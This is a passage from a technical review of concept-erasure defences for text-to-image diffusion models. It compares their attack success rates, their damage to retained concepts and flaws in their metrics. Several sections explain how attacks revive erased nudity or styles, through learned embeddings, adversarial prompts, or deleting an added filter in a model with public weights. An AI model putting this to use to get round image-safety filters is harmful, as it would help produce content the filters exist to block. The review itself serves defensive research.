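UnlearnDiffAtk normally optimises its prompts against the model under test, and in the AdvUnlearn experiments it succeeded against the unedited model every time. In this table it succeeds against the unedited model only 69.7% of the time, less often than against ESD, which suggests that the prompts were made for a different model. The figures for ESD (76.1%) and RECE (65.5%) also match, after rounding, results from earlier papers that aimed the attack at those methods. Yoon and colleagues say they tested with adversarial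 prompts from published attacks, and don't describe optimising new ones against SAFREE. The 28.2% for SAFREE is then a success rate for prompts that weren't designed to get past its filter, and an attacker who knew about the filter might do considerably better.

SAFREE slows the generation of every image. On an A6000 card with 100 denoising steps, an image takes 9.85 seconds with SAFREE and 6.78 with ESD. ESD needs about 4,500 seconds of training beforehand, so its total time is lower only after roughly 1,500 images.

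SAFREE transfers easily to other models. On SDXL, it lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk prompts from 34.5% to 24.6% and that of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 50.1% to 16.9%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the corresponding rates fell from 59.8% to 30.2% and from 52.8% to 16.5%, although Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded 43.0% of the time. CLIP scores changed by at most 0.25. Yoon and colleagues also applied SAFREE to the video generator CogVideoX, where the share of test prompts that produced sexual content fell from 75.75% to 30.30% and the share that produced violence fell from 80.12% to 59.03%.

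SAFREE leaves the model's weights unchanged but still alters images of other concepts. Yoon and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style and had GPT-4o name the artist of each image from five candidates. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh in 35% of the images generated from Van Gogh prompts, down from 95%, but its recognition of the other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%. With RECE, recognition of the other artists stayed at 93%, though GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh 80% of the time. By LPIPS, SAFREE changed the other artists' pictures much more than RECE did (0.31 against 0.08). SAFREE's FID of 36.35 on ordinary captions is further evidence of changed outputs, since Yoon and colleagues measured it against the original model's images rather than photographs.

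Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch SAFREE off, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. SAFREE suits a company that keeps the model on its servers and lets users send only prompts.

### Training on varied contexts

A less expensive alternative to a worst-case search is to write more varied training prompts. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, propose Diversified Unlearning, which adds contexts to an existing erasure method. For a target $c_e$, a replacement concept $c_r$ and a context $x$ such as "waving", the training loss becomes

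$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x+c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x+c_r)\|_2^2 ,$$

where the plus sign joins two pieces of text. The model learns to treat "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" as "a photo of a man waving". Waving appears on both sides, so the loss gives the model no reason to forget it.

A language model writes the contexts, and Pham and colleagues keep only prompts that reliably produce the target. Most versions use 20 prompts per concept. Whole prompts caused too much forgetting in closed-form methods such as UCE, so for those Pham and colleagues instead mix related token embeddings into the target's, at a share of 0.1%. None of this involves searching for attacks on the current model.

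The table gives the number of exposed body parts that a detector found on I2P after nudity removal. It also shows how recognisable retained celebrities were after ten others were removed, which a vision-language model scored out of 100. ACE is an erasure method from 2025.

| Method | Body parts, original | Body parts, diversified | Resemblance, original | Resemblance, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
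| ESD | 377 | 212 | 31.68 | 46.15 |
| UCE | 253 | 196 | 31.42 | 24.40 |
| Adversarial preservation | 355 | 172 | 14.97 | 51.15 |
| ACE | 39 | 49 | 76.72 | 75.05 |

Varied contexts helped the weaker methods most. They improved both erasure and retention for ESD and adversarial preservation, which a heavier retention penalty usually cannot do. UCE erased more but retained less, and ACE gained nothing here. Results on objects were also uneven. After five Imagenette classes were removed, the correct retained class was among a classifier's top five guesses for 91.2% of images from diversified ESD and 63.4% from plain ESD. For AGE, this figure fell from 93.5% to 76.1%, although erasure improved greatly.

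The contexts can also weaken erasure when a prompt only names the object. Across the five objects tested this way, ESD kept the named object out of the classifier's top five predictions 93.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the diversified version. Pham and colleagues found a related effect with celebrities, where moderately detailed contexts worked best and very detailed ones diluted the signal for the target.

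Their main robustness test adds the contexts to adversarial preservation, which already runs an inner search, though for concepts to protect. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46–54% to 39–41%, which is still high for an attack that needs no access to the model. Varied contexts cover more of the prompts people write, but evidently much less of what an attack can find.

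Pham and colleagues also added the method to defences that do train on adversarial prompts. Plain and diversified Receler both erased Henry Cavill completely, but diversification raised the resemblance score for other celebrities from 47.07 to 55.60. They report a 30% gain in retention with AdvUnlearn after erasing five objects. The two kinds of training seem to work well together, with the contexts mainly repairing the damage from the adversarial search.

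### UnHype: an adapter for each prompt

The strongest result without an adversarial search comes from *UnHype*, which reports that UnlearnDiffAtk never revived nudity. The method keeps the original weights frozen and adds a hypernetwork, a small network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the CLIP embedding of a prompt and produces a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to each chosen weight matrix. The adapter should suppress the target concept when the prompt asks for it and be close to zero when the prompt is harmless.

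The goal for the target is the ESD goal with a replacement concept in place of the empty prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{goal}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_r)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_r)]$$

The two-dimensional example used throughout has $(1,0.5)$ for the target, $(0.8,0.1)$ for a close replacement and $\eta=1$, which makes the goal $(0.6,-0.3)$. The squared distance from the original prediction to this goal is 0.8, compared with 5 for ESD's goal, so the model has to change much less.

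Training a separate adapter for every possible prompt would be impractical. The hypernetwork $H$ therefore also receives a step number $s$, and learns to output the adapter that ordinary fine-tuning would have reached after $s$ steps. The loss compares its own change between two steps with one step of gradient descent:

$$\|H(c_e,s+1)-H(c_e,s)+\rho\,\nabla\ell\|_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the squared distance to the goal and $\rho$ is the learning rate. A separate term keeps the adapter for retained concepts at its starting value of zero. For nudity, training uses five fixed pairs, such as "naked man" with "a fully dressed man". The procedure does not search for prompts that make the model generate the target concept again.

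With the adapter, a detector found 8 exposed body parts in images generated from 4,703 I2P prompts, compared with 743 for the unedited model. The CLIP score on ordinary captions was 31.43, slightly above the original model's 31.34. On Flux, a newer flow-matching model, the adapter reduced detections from 605 to 32. It adds about 6% to the time per image, far less than SAFREE, and one training run takes about two and a half hours.

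In the attack test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on none of the 95 prompts and Ring-A-Bell on one. UnlearnDiffAtk's true success rate could still be about 3%. More importantly, this test appears to be much easier than those in earlier papers. The next table compares UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates for nudity in this test and the earlier ones. The earlier figures for ESD and AdvUnlearn come from the AdvUnlearn paper, those for RACE from Kim and colleagues, and those for STEREO from Yin and colleagues.

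| Method | Earlier result | Result in *UnHype* |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.24% | 43.15% |
| RACE | 47% | 30.68% |
| STEREO | 30.99% | 4.21% |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 3.40% |
| UnHype | – | 0.00% |

The comparison figures in *UnHype* come from the STEREO paper. UnHype leads AdvUnlearn by about three prompts, on a test that AdvUnlearn also nearly passes. UnHype's better image quality, with an FID of 13.45 against AdvUnlearn's 15.84, may be a more reliable advantage.

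*UnHype* attributes its robustness to the hypernetwork's input, a summary of the whole prompt that changes little when an attack alters a few tokens. This is plausible for small alterations. But the original UNet can still draw the target, so the defence depends on the hypernetwork recognising every prompt for it. The experiments do not include an attack like CCE, whose learned embeddings often lie far from any ordinary description. As with SAFREE and Receler, a user who has the files can also delete the added network and recover the original model.

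UnHype preserves other concepts unevenly, which an average score does not show. Erasing "ship" reduced recognition of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes from 98.63% to 91.30%, although erasing "airplane" or "bird" barely changed it. The version that erases nudity also altered harmless images whose prompts contained a word associated with nudity, such as nude lipstick, a naked mole rat and a medical illustration.

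### SuMa searches after all

SuMa, from September 2025, uses an adversarial search, although it looks like another alternative to adversarial training because its main loss moves one subspace onto another. Nguyen and colleagues first run STEREO's repeated search for embeddings that revive the target, using Kumari's method for each erasure, and only then edit the original model.

From each round they keep two embeddings. The final one, $u_j$, revives the target. The other, $v_j$, comes from an early stage of the same search, when the images show something more general, such as a cat instead of Grumpy Cat. The early embeddings define the replacement automatically. For each key or value matrix $W$ in cross-attention, with $P$ as the projection onto the original outputs for the early embeddings, SuMa minimises

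$$\sum_j\|Wu_j-PWu_j\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j\|Wv_j-PWv_j\|_2^2 .$$

The first sum moves the target's outputs into the replacement subspace, and the second keeps the replacement's outputs there. Nguyen and colleagues add Kumari's loss, which reduced the rate at which CCE recovered Van Gogh's style from 76% to 5%.

SuMa targets narrow concepts, such as individual celebrities and dog breeds. The table shows averages for three objects (English springer, garbage truck and golf ball) and three celebrities on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The original model has an FID of 17.04. DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization) trains the model to prefer images with the target edited out over the originals.

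| Method | Objects, UnlearnDiffAtk | Objects, CCE | Objects, FID | Celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk | Celebrities, CCE | Celebrities, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 17% | 74% | 26.34 | 47% | 78% | 24.32 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 76% | 18.47 | 52% | 77% | 17.53 |
| DUO | 62% | 65% | 17.09 | 67% | 73% | 17.32 |
| STEREO | 5% | 5% | 27.33 | 3% | 2% | 26.33 |
| SuMa | 8% | 12% | 18.33 | 18% | 9% | 17.94 |

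SuMa is nearly as robust as STEREO and preserves image quality far better. Nguyen and colleagues measured the same training time for both, 23 minutes. SuMa did less well on copyrighted characters and similar individual figures, where FID rose to 22.34. Like STEREO, it has the advantage of training on CCE-style embeddings, although Nguyen and colleagues used different pictures for the test.

SuMa's method of finding a replacement fails for nudity because even the early embeddings produce it. Pushing the target's subspace away instead limited CCE's success rate to 12%, but FID rose to 22.12. DUO limited CCE to 7% and UnlearnDiffAtk to 6%, with a lower FID of 17.56. In Nguyen and colleagues' description, DUO does not search for adversarial prompts.

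### Better defences or weaker tests?

DUO's nudity result is the best evidence that erasure can resist attack without adversarial training, since it covers a learned-embedding attack and leaves image quality almost intact. DUO plausibly succeeds here because it trains on images of the target, so the erasure does not depend on one prompt, and because "undressed" and "dressed" are easy to tell apart in a picture. Grumpy Cat is harder to tell from an ordinary cat, and when Nguyen and colleagues tried a more distinct replacement by editing Grumpy Cat into a dog, other cats became dogs too. DUO's high failure rates on objects and celebrities suggest that the approach works only when the target and its replacement are easy to tell apart.

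The other results for methods that don't use an adversarial search are weaker evidence. SAFREE seems to have been tested on prompts made for other models, and UnHype against a mild version of UnlearnDiffAtk. Diversified Unlearning still fails on about four in ten Ring-A-Bell prompts. The attack success rate against MACE depends heavily on the test. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, it is 17.6% in Yoon and colleagues' comparison and 41.93% in *UnHype*'s. To show that a defence needs no adversarial training, researchers would have to optimise the attack against the complete defence, including its filter or hypernetwork, and also test attacks that use learned embeddings.

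Adversarial training does poorly by the same standard too. AdvUnlearn and RACE search for thousands of adversarial inputs, yet CCE defeats them about three times in four in the table above. For Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn 3% of the time and CCE 83%. The AdvUnlearn paper reported 28% for a learned-embedding attack on Van Gogh, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both results show that a search can miss inputs that defeat the erasure.

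One experiment in the SuMa paper shows how much STEREO's robustness depends on the coverage of its adversarial search. Nguyen and colleagues varied only the number of embeddings from that search used in STEREO's final erasure. The CCE attack succeeded 85.32% of the time on average with two embeddings, but 3.21% of the time with three. This makes a thorough adversarial search hard to replace for narrow concepts in a model with public weights.

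When a company never releases its weights, users cannot delete a filter or supply their own embeddings, so they cannot use CCE. A guard such as SAFREE or UnHype may then be enough if it withstands prompts written to defeat it.

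## What do retained concepts lose, and do the usual scores show it?

Erasing a concept can harm the rest of a model in four ways. Images may get worse in general, or match their prompts less well. The model may also get worse at generating concepts similar to the target, such as tigers when the target is cats. It may lose harmless concepts that often appear alongside the target, such as people when the target is nudity. FID measures general image quality and the CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts, but neither separately measures the effect on similar or accompanying concepts.

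### Why averages hide local damage

Suppose an erasure lowers the CLIP score of 1% of the test prompts from 0.31 to 0.20 and leaves the others unchanged. The mean falls by $0.01 \times 0.11 = 0.0011$, so a published score of 0.311 would become 0.310. Few readers would notice this change, even though the model might no longer generate what those prompts describe.

The usual test prompts make such damage even harder to see. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most concepts in COCO captions are only weakly related to the erased one, so scores on them mainly reflect overall usability. For example, if the erased concept is a painter, hardly any captions name a similar painter.

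### Why FIDs from different papers don't rank methods

FID compares the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of image features in two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Researchers estimate the feature mean and covariance $\Sigma$ used in FID from samples. If two sets of $n$ images come from the same distribution, their true means are equal, but the squared distance between the estimated means is still $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n$ on average. Halving the number of images doubles this error. AdvUnlearn's FIDs come from 10,000 COCO prompts and RACE's from 5,000 images, so RACE's FIDs would be somewhat higher even if the two models were equally good.

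Other details of the set-up also affect the scores. Unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 has an FID of 16.70 in the AdvUnlearn paper, 14.05 in the S-GRACE paper and 17.04 in the SuMa paper. That spread of 3 points is larger than the 2.6 points that AdvUnlearn added to the FID when it erased nudity. CLIP scores are just as hard to compare across papers, since ESD's nudity-erased model scores 0.302 in the AdvUnlearn paper and 0.793 in the RACE paper.

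SAFREE's FID uses the original model's images as its reference instead of photographs, so the original model would score 0. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, calculated both versions for seven methods, using 30,000 captions. Averaged over all target concepts, MACE had the best FID against photographs, 13.31, almost the same as the original model's 13.20. Against the original model's images it came fifth with 4.56, so MACE had changed the images considerably without making them much less like photographs.

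*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs twelve methods, including AdvUnlearn and SAFREE, through the same tests, with nine metrics and a public leaderboard for nudity. Using the same tests makes FIDs comparable across methods, but FID is still insensitive to whether a model has lost the ability to reproduce a particular painter's style.

### What happens to similar concepts

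The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark covers 33 targets in Stable Diffusion v1.5: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as cartoon characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. Moon and colleagues left out objects because few people would want a model to forget something as general as a car. They used 16,000 prompts per target and assessed six aspects: removal and image quality; prompt matching; precision; prompts in five other languages; resistance to the Ring-A-Bell attack; and computational efficiency.

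Two of their tests measure side effects directly. For "pinpoint-ness", they took the 100 dictionary words closest to the target by CLIP score and measured how often the model could still generate them. For "selective alignment", they gave the model prompts that named the target together with other things, and used a vision-language model to check whether the other things appeared. The table gives averages over the four categories. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) steers generation away from unwanted content without changing the weights.

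| Method | Target still appears | FID | Nearby words drawn | Rest of the prompt drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9% | 13.20 | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 13.82 | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| Kumari's method | 30.1% | 14.20 | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| SLD | 22.8% | 16.57 | 50.2% | 56.9% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 15.19 | 31.6% | 49.7% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 15.30 | 30.6% | 56.6% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 14.53 | 26.0% | 54.8% |
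| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 32.57 | 13.1% | 50.8% |

FID captures little of the loss in retained concepts, and ESD is the clearest example. ESD's FID is only 1.3 above the original model's, but ESD draws fewer than half as many of the nearby words as the original does.

Receler is the only method here that trains on adversarial prompts. It removes the target most thoroughly and still keeps slightly more of the nearby words than ESD does, so adversarial training doesn't have to increase the damage to neighbours. However, Receler does worst on the rest of the prompt, which is surprising because its mask is supposed to confine changes to the part of the image where the target appears. Receler has several unusual components, so we can't tell from its results alone which of them is responsible.

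A developer may want some of these words to be lost. Choosing words by CLIP score alone can admit near-synonyms of the target, which a good erasure should suppress. But that can't explain why erasing Pikachu with Receler apparently removed other yellow things too. After the erasure, the model drew a banana in one image out of ten, down from eight, and a yellow bird in one, down from ten.

AdvUnlearn was not among the seven methods, but *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested it with its default retain set of COCO objects. The paper's benchmark, EraseBench, groups each target with related concepts that should survive. The table shows how often CLIP recognised those concepts. The last column covers familiar pairs, such as "sun and moon", where the researchers erased one of the two.

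| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other member of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

AdvUnlearn and Receler, the two adversarially trained methods, preserve similar objects about as well as ESD and erase the target much more completely. CLIP still detected the erased object in 8.7% of AdvUnlearn's images and 24.5% of ESD's. UCE preserves similar objects best but left the erased object in 41.8% of its images. AdvUnlearn and Receler preserve similar artists much worse than ESD does.

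The result for artists is the strongest evidence that the usual scores miss damage to retained concepts. AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score barely changed when it erased Van Gogh. Yet across the 15 artist concepts in EraseBench, recognition of similar artists fell by more than 40 points. AdvUnlearn's retain prompts include objects but no painters, and the COCO captions used for scoring also lack painters.

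*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports a comparison more favourable to adversarial training. Its tests use COCO objects with added sizes, colours and materials, such as "small red metallic chair". Recognition of the concepts that should survive fell from 92.2% to 54.9% with AdvUnlearn and to 53.9% with ESD, so adversarial training caused no extra loss. The size of these drops is harder to trust, because UCE lost 25 points in these tests but only 2 on similar objects in EraseBench.

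The same experiments also found damage that object recognition misses. For example, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The retained object took on the target object's attribute in 35% of images before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards, depending on the method. AdvUnlearn (60%) and ESD (61%) were again almost equal.

### Harmless concepts that appear with the target

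Almost every picture of nudity contains a person, though the two concepts are not similar in the way that a tiger and a cat are. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RACE, call concepts like "person" CARE, a name taken from the paper's title. They distinguish these from harmful accompanying concepts, such as "naked", which should be erased along with the target.

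Their CARE score tests one harmless concept per target: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh and "freshwater" for tench. They prompt the edited model with phrases such as "a calm depiction of stars", then have CLIP compare each image with the chosen word $w^*$ and a set $\mathcal{O}$ of 80 unrelated COCO labels. The score is the share of the $S$ images for which the chosen word fits best:

$$\mathrm{CARE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w^*)=\max_{w\in\{w^*\}\cup\mathcal{O}}\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w)\Big]$$

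The paper lists eleven baselines, but none of the three tasks includes them all. Kumari's method appears as a twelfth for Van Gogh. Forget-Me-Not and SPM are fine-tuning methods without adversarial training. Kim and colleagues propose ReCARE.

| Method | "Person" after erasing nudity | "Stars" after erasing Van Gogh | "Freshwater" after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
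| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SPM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| RECE | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| Kumari's method | – | 0.90 | – |
| SalUn | – | – | 0.96 |
| EraseDiff | – | – | 0.93 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both train on adversarial inputs, damage retained concepts the most when they erase nudity and tench. The usual scores barely reflect some of this damage. After AdvUnlearn erased tench, FID rose only from 14.12 to 14.26, while the score for "freshwater" fell from 0.95 to 0.66. When AGE erased nudity, FID improved from 14.12 to 11.25, although the score for "person" fell from 0.97 to 0.79.

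A high retention score can also mean that a method erased very little. AGE and Forget-Me-Not scored 0.95 for keeping "freshwater", but without any attack a classifier still found a tench in 63.8% of AGE's images and 92.6% of Forget-Me-Not's. SalUn and EraseDiff also kept "freshwater" and removed the tench from ordinary prompts, but the CCE attack brought the tench back about nine times in ten.

Across methods and targets, the CARE score correlates strongly (0.905) with human counts of the images that contain the concept. But a high score is little evidence of image quality, because the alternatives are easy to rule out. A murky picture of water only has to look more like "freshwater" than like a toaster or a bus.

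A retained concept's score can depend heavily on the word used to test it. When Kim and colleagues tested ten words for people after erasing nudity, AdvUnlearn scored 0.36 on "person" and 0.20 on "human" but 0.86 on "woman" and 0.87 on "lady". The model can evidently still draw people but has lost the link between certain words and those images. One possible cause is that the language model used to screen AdvUnlearn's retain set removed "person" as too likely to lead to nudity.

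The scores also depend on the scoring model. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, raised AdvUnlearn's score for "person" from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of all, and lowered AGE's from 0.79 to 0.12. These results, from the paper's table, contradict its text, which states that the order of the methods stays consistent and that AdvUnlearn remains the weakest. Across the eleven models in the table, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about −0.3, or about 0.3 without AdvUnlearn. STEREO's losses are therefore better established than AdvUnlearn's, since STEREO does poorly on all ten words and also scores low with SigLIP.

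### How ReCARE protects accompanying concepts

ReCARE builds its retain set from images of the target concept. The original model generates 500 images, CLIP finds the 50 vocabulary tokens that best match each image, and the 100 most frequent tokens become candidates. Many candidates are unsuitable. For nudity, they include "naked", which should be erased, and "scarlett", which is irrelevant.

Two filters then narrow down the tokens. The first sorts them into six clusters and measures how much of each token's embedding $e_t$ lies outside the target's direction $e_c$, using $r(e_t)=\|e_t(I-e_ce_c^\top)\|_2$. It discards the cluster with the smallest average because it is too close to the target, and the one with the largest because it is unrelated. The second filter leaves out one token at a time from each remaining cluster and removes any token whose absence moves the cluster's average noticeably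 away from the target. SAFREE uses much the same test to flag words in a prompt. Usually 40 to 70 tokens remain.

Training then minimises the sum of two losses. With $\mathcal{D}$ as the surviving tokens and $H$ as the target's name plus two embeddings from STEREO's adversarial search, they are

$$\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta(\mathcal{D})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(\mathcal{D})\|_2^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta(H)-[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(\mathcal{D})-\epsilon_{\text{erase}}]\|_2^2 ,$$

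where $\epsilon_{\text{erase}}$ is the original model's average prediction for $H$. The first loss is the familiar retention penalty. The goal in the second is close to STEREO's. With the numbers from STEREO's two-dimensional example, and the surviving tokens in the anchor's place, ReCARE's goal is $(-0.37,-0.37)$, and STEREO's was $(-0.3,-0.4)$. The main changes are where the protected words come from and the separate penalty for keeping them.

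These changes appear to help a lot. For nudity, CCE succeeded 11.14% of the time against ReCARE and 19.55% against STEREO, and ReCARE also had the better FID and CLIP score. Training took 28 minutes on an H100. Like STEREO, ReCARE has an advantage on this attack because it trains on embeddings like those CCE produces.

### Is the combined score fair?

Kim and colleagues summarise each method in one number, RATIO. They plot three values on a radar chart and divide the triangle's area by the largest possible area. The values are $D$, the share of CCE attacks that fail; $U=(\text{CLIP score}-0.25)/0.07$; and $C$, the CARE score. The geometry reduces to

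$$\mathrm{RATIO}=\frac{DU+UC+CD}{3}.$$

ReCARE's values for nudity are 0.889, 0.790 and 0.94, which give a score of 0.76. The unedited model's values are 0.432, 0.909 and 0.97, which give 0.56, the same as AGE's score. A score that ties AGE with a model that has had nothing erased does not measure what a developer needs. The tie is possible because good retention can make up for failed erasure in the formula. A model with perfect values for $U$ and $C$ would score 0.33 even if every attack succeeded.

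RATIO also excludes FID, ordinary prompts and every attack except CCE. Leaving out FID helps ReCARE on Van Gogh, where its FID of 16.24 is worse than that of every other method except STEREO.

Five of the published nudity values don't follow from the formula:

| Method | Published RATIO | RATIO from the published inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| RECE | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.31 | 0.57 |
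| UCE | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| MACE | 0.10 | 0.39 |

At least three values look like copying errors. Those for SPM and Forget-Me-Not match their scores for tench, and MACE's matches its score for Van Gogh. With these corrected, ReCARE still ranks first and SPM second, although SPM produced nudity in 14% of images even without an attack. The separate scores clearly show ReCARE's lead over STEREO. It would be fairer to set a maximum attack success rate, discard the methods that exceed it, and compare retention among the rest.

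### What to retain and what to hold out

A retain set needs general prompts, but COCO objects alone leave too many concepts unprotected. It should also include distinct neighbours of the target, such as other painters when the target is a painter, and harmless things that usually appear in the same pictures. It should exclude synonyms of the target and anything that implies it.

A single linear layer shows why closeness is a problem. Let the target's embedding $c_e$ and a retained embedding $c$ both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The edit has to change the output for $c_e$ by $d$ and leave the output for $c$ alone, so it can use only the part of $c_e$ perpendicular to $c$. The smallest weight change that works has size

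$$\|\Delta W\|_F=\frac{\|d\|_2}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

At a similarity of 0.8, the weights must change 1.7 times as much as they would without the retained concept, and at 0.99, 7.1 times as much. With a fixed training budget or a penalty on large changes, the erasure will probably remain incomplete. An attacker can then look for the target near the embedding that training protected.

In experiments, retaining concepts close to the erased one weakened the erasure. When Kim and colleagues skipped both filters and kept tokens such as "naked", CCE's success rate rose from 11.14% to 27.05%, and the score for "person" fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.88. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the retain set one by one. Images of the other animals improved, but the model gradually began to generate cats again. They show this in sample images and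 give no rates, so it is still unknown how close a retained concept can be before it undoes the erasure. AdvUnlearn's screening of its retain prompts lowered attack success, probably for the same reason.

Concepts used to test retention must not appear in the retain set. "Person", "stars", "freshwater" and the ten words for people all come from the vocabularies that ReCARE protects in training. Its high CARE scores therefore show only that it preserves concepts it was trained to preserve. Training on half of the vocabulary and testing on the other half would show whether it also preserves concepts it was not trained to protect.

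How well a concept is protected may depend on the word chosen to protect it. In a preliminary test with STEREO, a detector found people in 64% of images generated from the prompt "A person" when the protected word was "person", and in 92% when it was "figure". Developers may have to try several words to find one that protects the concept.

The held-out concepts also shouldn't all be neighbours of the erased concept. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) object that choosing test concepts by similarity assumes in advance where the damage will be. Their method, which is unrelated to the CARE score, erases each concept in a set in turn and generates images of all the others each time. Bui and colleagues used the same procedure to find the two unrelated classes in NetFive that always suffered.

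## Does the robustness hold in conditions the training did not cover?

Adversarial training prepares a model for the inputs that its inner search can reach. An attacker may have others, depending mostly on their access to the model. Kim and colleagues divide attacks into white-box ones, which use the UNet's gradients, and black-box ones, which do not. A finer division shows what each defence addresses:

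| Attacker's access | Examples | Defences that search for such inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Ring-A-Bell, PEZ | AdvUnlearn, RACE, Receler, S-GRACE and AEGIS, indirectly |
| Gradients, used to write a text prompt | P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | The same five, indirectly |
| Free choice of embeddings | CCE | STEREO and SuMa directly, the others in part |
| Control of the weights | Restoring the original text encoder, deleting an added module | None |

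The first five defences in the table cover text indirectly because they search over embeddings, and every text prompt has an embedding. But each searches only a limited region, such as AdvUnlearn's prefixes or RACE's small box around the target. Learned embeddings can lie outside these regions, and Yin and colleagues admit that S-GRACE is weak against learned embeddings. Adversarial preservation and AGE aren't in the table because they search for concepts to protect or to use as replacements.

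The last row shows a limit of all these defences when the weights are public. Their inner searches hold the weights fixed, so training never prepares the model for changes to them.

Attacks with less access to the edited model are usually weaker, but attacks with the same access also differ greatly in strength. PEZ uses CLIP to write a prompt and needs no such access. In Kim and colleagues' test on nudity, PEZ succeeded against ESD 8% of the time, while the original prompts succeeded 14% of the time without any attack. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 80% of the time. Ring-A-Bell, another black-box attack, succeeded against ESD 69.72% of the time in Gong and colleagues' test, so resistance to PEZ is weak evidence of resistance to black-box attacks in general.

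### AdvUnlearn against learned embeddings

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with four attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk, PEZ and PH2P produce text prompts, while CCE learns a new embedding from pictures of the target. The table gives the ASR of each attack:

| Target concept | PEZ | PH2P | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3.52% | 5.63% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
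| Church | 2% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 0% | 0% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 4% | 6% | 8% | 44% |

CCE does better on every target. Robustness to text attacks also doesn't predict robustness to CCE. Nudity is the hardest concept to defend against UnlearnDiffAtk, but CCE succeeds more often on parachutes and garbage trucks than on nudity.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the search space. A text attack chooses from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 49,000 in CLIP, so it can reach only isolated points in the embedding space, while CCE can place its new token anywhere in that space. Since the embedding space includes every point that text can reach, the best embedding must be at least as effective as the best text prompt.

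This can't be the whole explanation, because AdvUnlearn's inner search also uses continuous embeddings. That search takes only 30 small steps from a random start, uses no images, and always keeps the target's name in the prompt. It may cover too little of the embedding space, or the wrong part of it.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a learned embedding can represent objects that the model never saw in training. CCE's success therefore doesn't prove that the edited model kept the original concept intact, because the embedding might rebuild it from other features. Running CCE on a model trained from scratch without the target would help distinguish between these explanations. Stronger tests developed later recover more from the edited models.

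### Why ESD has several attack success rates

Papers report very different ASRs for the same defence, concept and attack. The next table shows the results for ESD after erasing nudity, under UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Paper | ASR | Prompts | ESD without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73.24% | 142 from I2P | – |
| Yoon and colleagues | 76.1% | Probably the same 142 | 14.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 80% | 142 from I2P | 14% |
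| *UnHype* | 43.15% | 95 from I2P | 3.15% |

Yoon and colleagues' figure matches the 76.05% that the attack's inventors measured, so they probably used the same prompts. The first three results differ by at most about ten prompts, and each has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Chance or small differences between the researchers' copies of ESD could explain the spread.

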